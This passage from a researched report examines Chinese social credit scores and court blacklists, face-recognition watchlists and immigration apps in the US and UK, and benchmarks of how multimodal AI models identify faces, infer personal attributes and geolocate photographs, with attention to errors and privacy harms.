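This lets any good deed offset any bad one. Abusing a family member loses a person 50 points, and 300 hours of volunteering earns 50. Someone who did both would have 1,000 points, the same as someone who did neither, and an official who saw only the total could not tell them apart. During the pandemic the city added a 100-point reward for helping with disease control, twice the deduction for abuse. The formula puts family violence and volunteering on the same scale, without considering intent and context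 as a court would. Mixing unrelated conduct like this is one of the concerns behind the EU's ban on social scoring.

Seventy-one offences are severe enough to lower a resident's grade directly. A drunk-driving conviction, for example, takes someone from AAA to B.

Laws or regulations already covered 66% of the offences in the scheme and 83% of the severe ones. For those offences, the points add a second penalty to the legal one. The remaining third worry me more, because the city is penalising moral and social conduct that the law does not. The city can also change its rules quickly. It added a 10-point penalty for not wearing a mask during the pandemic, and more rewards for volunteering when it wanted to promote civic engagement.

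### Petitioners, villagers and officials

Political behaviour accounts for a quarter of the severe offences, more than any other category. Two-thirds of the political offences involve petitioning, in which people appeal to the authorities for help with a grievance. Petitioning is legal, but local officials often discourage it.

Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province with a very similar scheme, adopted penalties for petitioners in July 2018, according to South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China's social credit system*. Petitioning near a major government meeting lost a person 50 points, and doing so in a "sensitive area" of Beijing meant an automatic D. A man surnamed Gao sent more than 1,000 online letters about his mother's two-decade medical dispute. The city deducted 10 points for each of 95 repeated complaints, 950 in total, and he fell to a D.

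Meritown's rules also favour urban residents. SCCEI reports that rural residents face 28% of penalties, compared with 12% for urban residents, and get 6% of reward opportunities, compared with 48%. These are presumably shares of the rules that apply only to particular groups, since 81% of the reward rules and 67% of the penalty rules apply to everyone. If so, about 11 reward rules are for urban residents and one or two are for rural residents. These few rules still matter to a villager who wants an AAA, because most rewards open to everyone are small, such as 2 points for 10 hours of volunteering.

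Government employees have more ways to earn and lose points. They can lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to a member of the public. They must also earn bonus points every year to stay eligible for promotion, and since 2020 only volunteering has counted toward this requirement. Public school teachers lose 20 points for working as private tutors. The scheme is therefore partly a staff disciplinary code, which is missing from the usual image of a state scoring its citizens.

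### Daily life in Rongcheng

Rongcheng's city hall started each of its 740,000 adult residents with 1,000 points. A traffic ticket deducted 5 points, and a city-level award, such as one for heroism, added 30. An official told Mistreanu that every change had to be backed by official documents. About 90% of residents had an A grade, so grades did little to distinguish one resident from another.

Some villages ran their own schemes. In Jiakuang Majia, the South China Morning Post followed Yang Qiuyun, one of ten "information gatherers", who recorded good deeds with pen and paper and added up the points on an old calculator. One man earned 2 points for spending eight hours putting up a basketball hoop. Another earned 30 for giving the village a television worth 3,000 yuan, about $445. At 2 points per eight hours, the first man would have had to work 120 hours to earn as many. High scorers got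 extra rice, cooking oil and cash. Yang said nobody had lost any points in the scheme's first year.

Few people the newspaper spoke to in the city centre had heard of their score. Public employees had, because permanent jobs at public institutions required at least an A. One senior hospital employee said she drove more carefully as a result. People with a D could not apply for government jobs or get government subsidies, and faced limits on loans.

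Mistreanu noticed that drivers in Rongcheng stopped for pedestrians, which she had not seen in any other Chinese city. A local entrepreneur attributed this to the points. The points may have been the cause, but drivers also faced fines, and nobody compared Rongcheng with a similar city that had no scheme.

In 2010, Suining county in Jiangsu province scored residents on things like education and online behaviour, and gave high scorers faster promotion and access to top schools. State media attacked the scheme as arbitrary, one newspaper compared it to the "good citizen" certificates that Japan issued during its wartime occupation, and the county cancelled it. Later schemes in larger cities were often voluntary and attracted little interest. MERICS found that about 5% of people in Xiamen, 1.5% in Wuhu and 15% in Hangzhou had activated an account.

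MERICS compares city scoring to an airline loyalty programme and says the central authorities have banned punishments for low scores. This description seems right for Hangzhou and Xiamen but doesn't fit the Meritown rules, under which every adult has a score and police monitor anyone rated D.

### What do residents think of it?

MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* reports that 80% of survey respondents approved of social credit. More than 80% used a commercial scheme, but only 7% knew they were part of a local government pilot. Even in places that had a pilot, only 11% knew they were part of it. Many of those who approved may therefore have been thinking of Zhima's perks, and some may have been reluctant to criticise a government policy.

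Approval of social credit also depends on what people have heard about it. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Kostka (2022) describes an experiment she and two colleagues ran with 750 college students. Telling students about the system's potential for repression reduced their support, by 12% according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*. The researchers also found that only 2.8% of the 650 state media reports they examined contained anything negative about social credit.

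A separate study by Liu found higher support for social credit among people who were wealthy, educated or registered as urban residents, and lower support among Communist Party members and others with ties to the state. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* suggests that people with state ties may resent the additional scrutiny, and Meritown's rules for government staff would be a good reason for that resentment.

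### The court blacklist

Someone with a low score in Rongcheng might lose a heating discount or a government job. Being on the court blacklist can stop people from flying. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum told the South China Morning Post that the scores were propaganda to promote trustworthiness, and that blacklists were the real means of enforcement.

The Supreme People's Court's listing rules, *最高人民法院关于公布失信被执行人名单信息的若干规定* (2017), cover people who could obey a judgment but refuse to, and people who obstruct enforcement, for example by hiding assets or forging evidence. People who obstruct enforcement normally stay on the list for two years, and a court can add up to three more in serious cases, but the two-year term does not apply to people who only refuse to pay. A court can remove someone early if they comply, and it may not list someone for refusing to pay if it has already frozen enough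 of their property to cover the debt.

The courts publish the names and share them with airlines and railway companies, which check buyers' ID card and passport details and refuse to sell plane or high-speed rail tickets to anyone on the list. By July 2019 the courts had listed more than 14.5 million people, about 1% of the population, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019). The system had blocked about 27.3 million plane ticket purchases and nearly 6 million train ticket purchases. People on the list also can't stay at luxury hotels or send their children to expensive private schools.

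In 2013 the investigative journalist Liu Hu published an article accusing a man of extortion. The man sued him for defamation and won, and the court ordered Liu to pay. Liu sent the money to the wrong account, and learned he was on the blacklist only when a travel app refused to sell him a ticket. He paid again and sent the judge proof, but he was still on the list when Mistreanu wrote about him in 2018. An ID number would have prevented the confusion over the eviction suit in the invented flat viewing, but it did not help Liu, because the courts had identified the right man and failed to update his record.

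Penalties can also be out of proportion to the debt. MERICS mentions a company that owed 600 yuan, less than $100, and was put on the same blacklist as companies that had defaulted on billions. Some public schools have refused children because their parents were on the debtor list, although the official restriction covers only private schools.

The list has recently been growing more slowly. Courts added 1.033 million entries in the first half of 2025, 2.46% fewer than a year earlier, according to gmt8press' news flash *Supreme Court* (2025). In January 2026 a senior court official told China Daily that the numbers had fallen for a second year, and called this a sign that enforcement was working. Courts may also be listing debtors more selectively. gmt8press' *Strictly distinguish between dishonest and incapable persons subject to enforcement* reports that the Supreme People's Court has been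 telling lower courts to distinguish debtors who won't pay from those who can't. If judges follow this instruction, they will list fewer people even if nobody becomes more willing to pay.

### Do cameras feed the scores?

None of the systems described here routinely uses face recognition. The blacklist uses court records and ID numbers, and the city schemes rely on administrative records and people like Yang. MERICS calls social credit the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring projects, and found officials running parts of it with Excel spreadsheets and the messaging app WeChat. The police run the country's large camera networks as separate programmes, some of which are much more invasive.

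A camera could still affect a score indirectly. If one catches a driver speeding in Meritown and the police issue a fine, the driver can lose points for the fine. Some cities chose to avoid this, including Weihai, where officials left jaywalking and running red lights out of their scoring. MERICS last updated its research in 2022, so there may be newer connections it doesn't cover. In a 2026 study, Lin warns that AI and detailed profiles built from people's digital traces could in the future turn social ratings into a tool for behavioural surveillance.

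The popular picture, in which cameras watch everyone and an algorithm updates their score, combines several real things. China has extensive camera surveillance. Zhima calculated personal scores from consumer data, and MERICS says people often confuse it with the government's system. In its 2014 plan, the government promised a national system by 2020 that would make it hard for discredited people "to take a single step". Foreign politicians added to the alarm, including Mike Pence, who as US vice-president described a system for "controlling virtually every facet of human life".

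The real systems are still harmful. They are used to enforce China's laws, including its repressive ones, and local officials have extended their use further, without needing a score or a camera in the two cases that follow. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who withdrew their children from schools with a compulsory Mandarin curriculum. During the pandemic, the city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient.

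### Policy since 2025

The central government has been trying to standardise social credit and restrain local officials. In March 2025 the general offices of the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines on improving the system. A national list of penalties permits 14 measures, including limits on travel abroad, spending and schooling, as NDRC's *关于《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）》的说明* (2025) explains. Public bodies may not impose other penalties that reduce people's rights or add to their obligations unless a law, regulation or central policy document allows it. That exception is broad because it lets the Party and the State Council authorise a new penalty without a law. The government reissued the list in April 2026, still with 14 measures, according to gmt8press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026).

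Scoring is now developing mainly around companies. *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (Backer, 2026) translates a State Council plan from 29 March 2026. Government departments will grade companies from A to D for compliance with laws and regulations, at least once a year and under published rules. Credit agencies will separately assess the risk that a company defaults. Keeping the two assessments separate avoids one of Meritown's problems, since a company's compliance record and its ability to pay are different things. However, the plan also encourages credit agencies to use the government's grades.

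Under the plan, a company can apply for "credit repair" once a minimum period has passed. The authority that recorded the violation then decides whether to clear it, and credit agencies must update their records to match. Ministries have until the end of 2026 to clean up company ratings that local governments introduced without following national rules.

Company ratings can still affect individuals. MERICS notes that when the authorities blacklist a company for serious violations, they can also punish its legal representative and the people directly responsible. The 2026 plan does not create a score for ordinary residents.

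China has not enacted a national social credit law. Officials circulated a first draft within government in December 2020, and NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed the law as "not yet enacted" in January 2026. The legislature's plan for the year, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (NPC Standing Committee, 2026), lists 34 bills for review and others for preparation, but no social credit law, even after an April revision. The plan leaves room for additions, but for now the main limits on social credit penalties come from policy documents that the government can rewrite without a vote.

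## Where are face matches already joined to records?

Some shops, arenas and immigration officers outside China identify people by their faces, whereas China's court blacklist identifies people by their ID numbers when they try to buy a ticket. A face match brings up a record while the person is still there. The record may be a single line accusing someone of shoplifting, or a government file with a birth date and immigration history.

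### Rite Aid's watchlist

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of its stores between 2012 and 2020. Its system captured faces, identified people on a watchlist and prompted staff to act. Most public information about the system comes from a complaint the FTC filed in December 2023, which Rite Aid settled without a trial.

According to the complaint, the watchlist listed tens of thousands of people whom employees suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Their pictures came from security cameras, employees' phones and sometimes news reports, and many were blurred or badly lit. An entry could include a name, a year of birth and a note of what the person was suspected of doing. When the software found a match, employees got an alert on their phones, in some cases with an instruction to approach the customer or call the police.

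The FTC said the system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, more than 130 stores, from New York to Seattle, received over 900 alerts for the same person on the list. Employees followed customers, searched them, or accused them of theft in front of friends and family. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. False alerts were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas, which fits the differences in false match rates that NIST has measured.

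Customers had little chance of correcting a mistake, because Rite Aid didn't tell them it was using face recognition and discouraged employees from mentioning it. The FTC alleged that the company hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it and didn't track how often alerts were wrong, so it had little chance of noticing mistakes itself.

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the photographs and any algorithms it had developed from them. Rite Aid said it disagreed with the allegations, which concerned a pilot programme it had ended more than three years earlier. The company closed its last stores in October 2025, before the ban expired.

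### Why most alerts can be wrong

Better photographs and training would have helped Rite Aid, but even a good system can produce mostly false alerts when few of the people it scans are on the list. Suppose 10,000 people visit a shop and five of them are on its watchlist. If the software recognises 90% of listed visitors and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it will produce on average 4.5 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so about 69% of its alerts will be wrong.

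With $N$ visitors, of whom $L$ are listed, a hit rate of $h$ and a false alert rate of $f$, the formula is

$$\text{share of alerts that are wrong} = \frac{f(N-L)}{f(N-L)+hL}$$

Employees at the shop see only the software's alerts, and more than two-thirds of those are for the wrong person. The supplier could still truthfully advertise that the software judges 99.9% of visitors correctly, since it makes only about 10.5 mistakes in 10,000 and nearly all of those 10,000 are people it correctly ignores.

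The next table changes one number at a time.

| Case | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4.5 | 10 | 69% |
| The software recognises every listed visitor | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| Only one visitor is on the list | 0.9 | 10 | 92% |
| 50 visitors are on the list | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| The software wrongly flags 0.01% of other visitors | 4.5 | 1 | 18% |

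Reducing false alerts helps far more than recognising more of the listed people, which makes little difference. A longer watchlist causes more false alerts because the software compares each visitor with everyone on it. With a false match rate of one in a million, about 0.1% of visitors trigger a false alert if the list has 1,000 faces, and about 1% if it has 10,000. If the extra 9,000 people live too far away to visit, the shop gets about 100 false alerts for the same 4.5 correct ones.

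Someone who looks like a listed shoplifter may set off a false alert on every visit, while most customers never set one off.

Employees can reject bad matches by comparing the two faces. If they threw out eight of the ten false alerts and kept all the correct ones, only about 31% of the remaining alerts would be wrong. To do that, they would have to be much better at matching faces than the untrained people in the tests described earlier, and they would have to decide quickly, while the suspected thief is in the shop.

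### Facewatch in British shops

Facewatch, a British company, runs a watchlist that shops share. A shop reports someone it suspects of theft or violence and submits camera footage, and Facewatch can then alert nearby subscribers when that person enters their shops. Entries normally last a year, and the system deletes the faces of customers who don't match. Facewatch has said that a person chosen for their unusual skill at recognising faces confirms each match before an alert goes out. Shop staff then decide whether to watch the customer, offer help or ask them to leave.

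The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, ended an investigation of Facewatch in March 2023, after the company had agreed to changes such as focusing on repeat offenders and serious offences. The regulator accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate reason for using the technology.

Checking faces carefully doesn't help if the list is wrong. In 2025, staff at two Home Bargains shops in Manchester told a customer, Danielle Horan, to leave. Facewatch had matched the right woman, but a shop had reported her for stealing about £10 worth of toilet roll that she had paid for. She had to contact the retailer and Facewatch to find out what she was accused of, and a review then confirmed that she had paid. Like the blacklisted journalist Liu Hu, she was correctly identified, but her record was wrong.

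Staff can also approach the wrong person after a correct alert. In early 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's in south London told a customer to leave after an alert about someone else. Sainsbury's blamed its employees rather than the software. The customer had never been on the watchlist, but to find that out he had to send Facewatch a photograph of himself and a copy of his passport.

Facewatch advertises 99.98% accuracy. If that means false alerts on 0.02% of visitors, the shop in the worked example would get two false alerts for every 4.5 correct ones, so about three in ten alerts would be wrong. That would be a good result compared with the others in the table. The real proportion of wrong alerts also depends on how many listed people visit, so it can't be calculated from the advertised figure alone.

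### Madison Square Garden's lawyers

Madison Square Garden Entertainment has used face recognition to keep out people it had no reason to suspect of any crime. In 2022 the company, whose venues include the New York arena and Radio City Music Hall, barred lawyers from about 90 firms that were suing it. It could find many of their faces on the firms' websites, along with their names and employers.

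That November, guards stopped Kelly Conlon at Radio City when she arrived for the Christmas show with her daughter's Girl Scout troop, and her daughter went in without her. Conlon worked for a New Jersey firm that was suing a restaurant linked to the company, but she wasn't involved in the case. She said the guards knew her name and her firm before she told them.

The company argued that lawsuits create an adversarial atmosphere and said it had warned the firms. A New York judge ruled that the company could refuse to sell the lawyers tickets to concerts and shows, but had to admit those who arrived with valid tickets. An appeals court lifted that order in March 2023.

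The match was correct, so Conlon had no error to report, whereas someone on a shoplifting watchlist can at least disprove the accusation. A more accurate face search would only make the policy more effective. A lawyer could get off the list by changing firms or waiting for the lawsuit to end. Guards with a folder of photographs could hardly have barred every lawyer at 90 firms.

### Mobile Fortify

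Mobile Fortify gives immigration officers much more information than a shop gets. ICE has used the app since May 2025. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs border checks, operates the systems behind it. Both agencies are part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* quotes a leaked email telling officers to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know".

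An officer photographs someone's face, and the app sends the picture to a CBP service built for checking travellers. If the search finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingers, and the app searches a fingerprint database. After a match, the screen can show a name, date of birth, immigration file number, family relationships, and whether the person may be a citizen or have overstayed a visa, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*. The officer can act on these records immediately, but the app doesn't compute a score for the person.

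#### Who is in the gallery?

Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the app draws on government databases of more than 1.2 billion face images. Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a guide from an immigrant rights group, says these include photographs from passports, visas, airports, border crossings and "trusted traveller" schemes, which let approved travellers pass through airport checks faster. Many US citizens are therefore in the databases simply because they have travelled.

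It isn't clear how many of these images each scan is compared with, and DHS hasn't published enough for outsiders to estimate the number of false matches.

DHS documents also mention a "Fortify the Border Hotlist" without explaining how people get onto it. Just Futures Law points out that the app may show details only for people on this list, or for anyone it matches. The first would make it a watchlist, while the second would let an officer look up almost anyone who has crossed the border or applied for a passport.

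#### How certain is a match?

DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* describes the app's results as "possible matches". The entry doesn't mention a confidence score or say how similar two faces must be before the app reports a match. But according to Just Futures Law, ICE officials have called a match a "definitive" determination of someone's status and said that officers may ignore a birth certificate that contradicts it.

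*Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents scanned teenagers outside an Illinois high school. A face match can at best show which record belongs to a person, and that record may be out of date or wrong. A US-born teenager who has never had a passport might not be in the gallery of photos being searched, in which case any match would be to someone else.

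The app has also misidentified adults. A CBP official testified that it returned two different wrong names for a woman officers had detained in Oregon. An officer who saw both names would have good reason to doubt them, but one who scanned her only once would not. In a separate case about local police, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November 2026 that a face match alone cannot justify an arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

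#### Refusing a scan and correcting a mistake

404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* describes an internal DHS privacy review from February 2025 that establishes ICE's no-refusal rule. Officers don't have to give people a privacy notice when they take the picture. DHS stores the photograph and its location for 15 years, even if the person is a citizen or the search finds nothing, so a later search might use the record of a failed one.

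The review concluded that the app needed a full privacy impact assessment and a public notice about its records. Biometric Update found that ICE had published neither specifically for Mobile Fortify and was relying on a 2019 assessment of another database. That assessment covered biometric data about people ICE already knew, so it is a poor fit for an app meant to identify strangers.

DHS's 2025 inventory lists the app as "deployed" and "high-impact", but it lists pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment and the creation of an appeal process as "in progress". Officers were therefore using the app before DHS had finished setting up a way to challenge a wrong result.

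#### The version for local police

CBP made another app, Mobile Identify, for local police who help with immigration enforcement. It gave officers less information, just an instruction after each scan either to contact ICE or to let the person go. This protects some personal details, but the officer can't notice if the record describes someone of the wrong age, just as a landlord who saw only "Record(s) Found" couldn't judge the shoplifting charge behind it.

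CBP withdrew Mobile Identify in December 2025, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*. But a privacy document reported in June 2026 describes another app for local officers, the ICE Task Force Module, which DHS could offer to more than 1,000 agencies. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites a report that the module is probably a version of Mobile Fortify.

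### The data tools used beside it

Mobile Fortify identifies people an officer has already met, so ICE uses other software to decide where to look for people. One such tool, ELITE, from the data company Palantir, maps possible deportation targets, opens a file on each and gives a confidence score for their address.

That score estimates how likely the address is to be current. It doesn't measure how dangerous someone is or whether a face match is correct. It still affects whom officers encounter, because they can work efficiently in a neighbourhood with many high-scoring addresses. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises a January 2026 report that ICE was choosing "target-rich" areas in this way and then using face, fingerprint and licence-plate scans on people it found there. A neighbour whom nobody was looking for can therefore be scanned too.

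The same project cites reporting that Mobile Fortify might soon include data from commercial brokers such as LexisNexis. If it did, a face scan could bring up the kind of broker records described earlier, with their errors and bad matches. DHS also plans a single system for searching the faces, fingerprints and iris scans that its agencies hold, although the agencies' databases use incompatible formats.

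### Lawsuits over the scans

Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026 over its immigration operation in the Chicago area. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) also challenges what it calls the "Biometric Scanning Policy". According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*, the complaint says that agents had used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times and were building, without warrants, a registry of people inside the country.

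Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the suit because it was filed too late and didn't establish standing, meaning the right to bring the case. Neither reason concerns whether the scanning is legal. Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) reported on 1 December that the state and city can refile by 1 February.

Another lawsuit alleges that DHS uses these records to punish people later. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, filed it in July 2026 with three citizens who had been watching immigration agents at work. In EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), Nicole Cleland says a Border Patrol agent told her he had "facial recognition". Jacquelyn Ivey and Anna Walker say agents pointed phone cameras at their faces. All three allege that DHS retaliated against them, and the complaint says its methods include cancelling observers'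 trusted traveller status.

If this is true, the records led to a list status that affected how the government treated people at an airport, far from where agents had photographed them. But the complaint doesn't prove that DHS used face recognition to identify Ivey and Walker. Agents also photographed both women's licence plates, and Ivey says they demanded her ID, so DHS could have identified them without using their faces.

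Other court records make the route more plausible. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes records from a case in Maine that show how ICE data about a person can reach CBP's border screening. The records do not show why any particular traveller lost their status.

EPIC argues that the Privacy Act forbids agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their free speech rights. The Act has an exception for records within the scope of authorised law enforcement, so the case may depend on whether DHS had a legitimate reason to investigate people for watching agents. House Democrats have proposed a simpler limit that would let DHS use Mobile Fortify only at ports of entry and require it to destroy citizens' photographs within 12 hours.

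### I-XRAY and camera glasses

Two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed in 2024 that private individuals could build something similar from products already on sale. Their I-XRAY demonstration connected Meta's camera glasses to PimEyes. An AI model read the web pages PimEyes found to identify a likely name, and people-search sites supplied details such as an address and relatives. The information then appeared on a phone.

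I-XRAY had no watchlist, so anyone whose face was online could turn up in the results. In a video, the students used what they found to greet strangers as if they had met before. The system captured faces, identified people and linked them to records, but it didn't score anyone. The wearer of the glasses decided what to do with the information.

The students didn't release their code, and they published advice on opting out of the services they had used. Their video shows that the combination could work, but it presents successful examples and gives no error rate. A stranger can deny being the person named in the search result, but can't correct it if the wearer walks away.

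Meta correctly pointed out that the students could have used photographs from any camera, since the identification relied mostly on PimEyes and the people-search sites. But someone holding up a phone is easier to notice than someone looking through glasses. Meta's glasses have a light that shows when they are recording, though *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) mentions people modifying them to disable it.

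### Meta's NameTag

Meta considered building face recognition into its first camera glasses in 2021 but dropped the idea because of technical and ethical problems. In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Meta was working on the feature again, under the name Name Tag. *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (Biometric Update, 2026) reports that an internal memo proposed launching it during a "dynamic political environment", when critics would be busy with other concerns. Meta reportedly considered recognising a user's contacts on its platforms, and possibly strangers with public accounts, but not everyone a user might meet.

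EPIC (2026) asked the FTC and nine state regulators to block the feature, warning that people could use it to identify strangers at protests, clinics and places of worship. Meta said it was still considering its options and would be careful if it released anything.

In June, *WIRED* found unactivated NameTag code in the Meta AI app, which people use with the glasses. According to Horne, core parts had been there since as early as January. Meta removed the code a day after the report. Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026) says the app was on more than 50 million phones. It also quotes Andy Stone, a Meta vice-president, who called the feature purely exploratory and said, "No final decision has been made on what to do here, if anything."

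*Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had also said the feature "does not exist". That is defensible if "feature" means something customers could use, but it is misleading about how far the work had gone, since Meta had already put parts of the system on millions of phones. The dormant code doesn't show that Meta identified anybody through the glasses, though Meta may not have abandoned the idea just because it removed the code.

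In September, Kimery (2026) reported in *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* on a lawsuit accusing Meta of extracting biometric data from Facebook and Instagram photographs for a face recognition system intended for the glasses. If Meta did this, it may have used data from people who had never met anyone wearing the glasses.

Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, reports on a separate lawsuit whose plaintiffs accuse Meta of using recordings made with the glasses to train AI and letting contractors view them. On 31 August they expanded the case to include bystanders, who could not have agreed to these uses even if they noticed the camera. Meta disputes the allegations. Because the suit concerns how recordings are handled, its outcome might not settle whether Meta may offer NameTag.

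#### The accessibility case

Meta reportedly planned to introduce NameTag at a conference for blind people before offering it to the general public. A blind person may not know that a friend is across the room, or who has just joined a conversation, until somebody speaks. People with prosopagnosia, who have great difficulty recognising faces, have a similar problem. Glasses could tell both groups who is there without making them hold up a phone or ask for names.

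This is a strong argument for recognising people the wearer already knows. Microsoft's Seeing AI, an app for blind people, has let users train it to recognise friends and colleagues. Glasses could do the same with a small gallery of people who have agreed to be in it, which would also produce few false matches.

The argument is weaker for identifying strangers from their public accounts. Sighted people can't normally tell a stranger's name by looking either, so the wider feature would give its users a new ability rather than one sighted people already have. A blind person at a conference might reasonably want to know who is speaking, but the organiser could offer a temporary gallery that attendees choose to join, which would help without letting the wearer identify everyone else they pass.

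## What do multimodal models add?

In the I-XRAY demonstration, a face search engine found matching photographs, and an AI model only read the web pages they came from. A multimodal model, which takes images as well as text and can reason about both, could also look for clues in the original photograph, decide which records describe the same person and write up the result. Such models still seem to be worse than specialist software at comparing faces. They make more difference to the parts of an investigation that used to need a person.

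### Recognising a face

In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) gave models pairs of face photographs from six standard test sets and asked whether both showed the same person. The best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 97% for a specialist network that computes face templates and 50% for guessing. With a gap of 30 years between the photographs, the figures were 66% and 98%. If the model's errors fell equally on matching and non-matching pairs, searching a gallery of 1,000 strangers would produce about 190 false matches.

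These results date from October 2025 and cover only models that anyone can download, because the test sets' licences ruled out commercial ones. Newer models may well do better, though size alone didn't help much. InternVL3 averaged 72.6% with 38 billion parameters and 72.1% with 8 billion.

A face search also needs finely graded scores, so that the operator can set a strict threshold. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (March 2026) tested nine models and found only four whose scores were fine enough to reach a false match rate of one in 1,000. One model produced only two different scores. A search of the whole web needs a false match rate thousands of times lower than that one-in-1,000 level.

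General models can sometimes name a famous person from memory, without a gallery of reference photos, but this ability varies a lot. *VLMs Need Words* (April 2026) reports that InternVL3.5-14B recognised only two of the celebrities it was shown. It identified Barack Obama in all four pictures, but called Lionel Messi "Cristiano Ronaldo" twice and gave two other wrong names.

Even when a model gives the correct name, it may not have recognised the face. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces a public figure's face in a well-known photograph with a synthetic one and asks models who is in the picture. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model released that year, still named the missing person in 62% of its responses, apparently because it recognised the scene. Recognising the scene would not help identify a stranger in a doorbell picture, and it could mislead a user whose picture happened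 to resemble a famous one.

A developer who wants accurate face matching can connect a general model to specialist software instead. In *FusionAgent* (2026), a general model judges how clear and close the person in a video is, then chooses which recognition tools to run.

### Inferring attributes from a scene

Attribute inference means working out a fact about someone, such as their income or home town, from clues that do not state it. Developers usually had to train earlier software for each attribute, as Kachur's team did for personality. With a general model, a user can ask about any attribute.

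*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) tested six models on more than 500 invented social media users. Software gave each user 12 private attributes, then wrote posts and generated pictures to match. The six models tried to work out the attributes, and two AI models scored their answers from 0 to 100. One of the scorers, GPT-4o, was also among the six models tested. The table shows the average scores across all six.

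| Attribute | Posts only | Posts and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 19 | 93 |
| Age | 7 | 44 |
| Occupation | 59 | 72 |
| Health | 35 | 43 |
| Location | 50 | 48 |
| Hobbies | 70 | 62 |
| Income | 1 | 2 |

Pictures helped most with predicting things people can see. They barely helped with predicting income, which a landlord or lender would probably most want to know. In the invented example of the flat viewing, the data broker's estimate was already a guess, and a model that looked through the woman's holiday photographs would have been a poor substitute for it.

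Twenty computer science students did the same task on a sample of the profiles, with search engines and AI tools allowed, and averaged 37. The study reports averages of 47 to 54 for four of the models, but averaging its scores for the 12 attributes gives only 39 to 49. The students did better than all four models on education and relationships. The difference in time was larger, with the students taking 486 minutes and the models between 57 and 196.

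AI wrote the clues and marked the answers, so the profiles may have been unusually easy for AI to read. The models are also old. They included GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Working out where a photograph was taken

For years, specialist software has estimated where photographs were taken. PlaNet divided the world into cells and picked the most likely cell for each photograph, while GeoCLIP learned to match photographs with places. General models can do this without special training by combining visual details with knowledge of geography, and they can search the web to check their guesses. *GEO-Detective* had built an agent of this kind by November 2025.

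In the most recent test, *Not Where You Think* (October 2026), Shi, Xiao and colleagues collected 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding landmarks and anything that stated the location.

| Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Cost per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.7% | 58.5% | $0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.0% | 48.4% | $0.12 |

Both are cheaper, faster versions of their developers' models, and Google has released newer Flash models since. Most of the photographs came from existing public collections, so the models may have seen some of them in training. A user also can't tell from these percentages which quarter of the answers are within a kilometre.

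Climate, vegetation and building density mostly narrowed a photograph down to a region, while small local details helped most in finding the exact place. Altering those details before a photograph is released therefore gives people some protection. When Shi and colleagues used software to change a few of them, the share of photographs that Gemini located to within one kilometre fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. This doesn't help people who are photographed by strangers.

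### Linking scattered clues to one person

Several weak clues can identify someone when few people share all of them. Suppose that in a city of a million, one person in 100 is a nurse, one in 200 lives beside a particular park and one in 500 owns a greyhound. If these clues are independent, the expected number of strangers who fit all three is only 0.1, so a nurse with a greyhound who lives by that park is probably the right person. But if the model has mistaken a whippet for a greyhound, the search will exclude the right person and may return someone else.

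Classical record linkage matches records about the same person using structured fields such as surname and birth date. In 2006 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov extended it to film ratings, and matched anonymous Netflix customers to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method still needed structured data. A language model can extract identifying clues from ordinary writing, and a multimodal model can also extract them from pictures.

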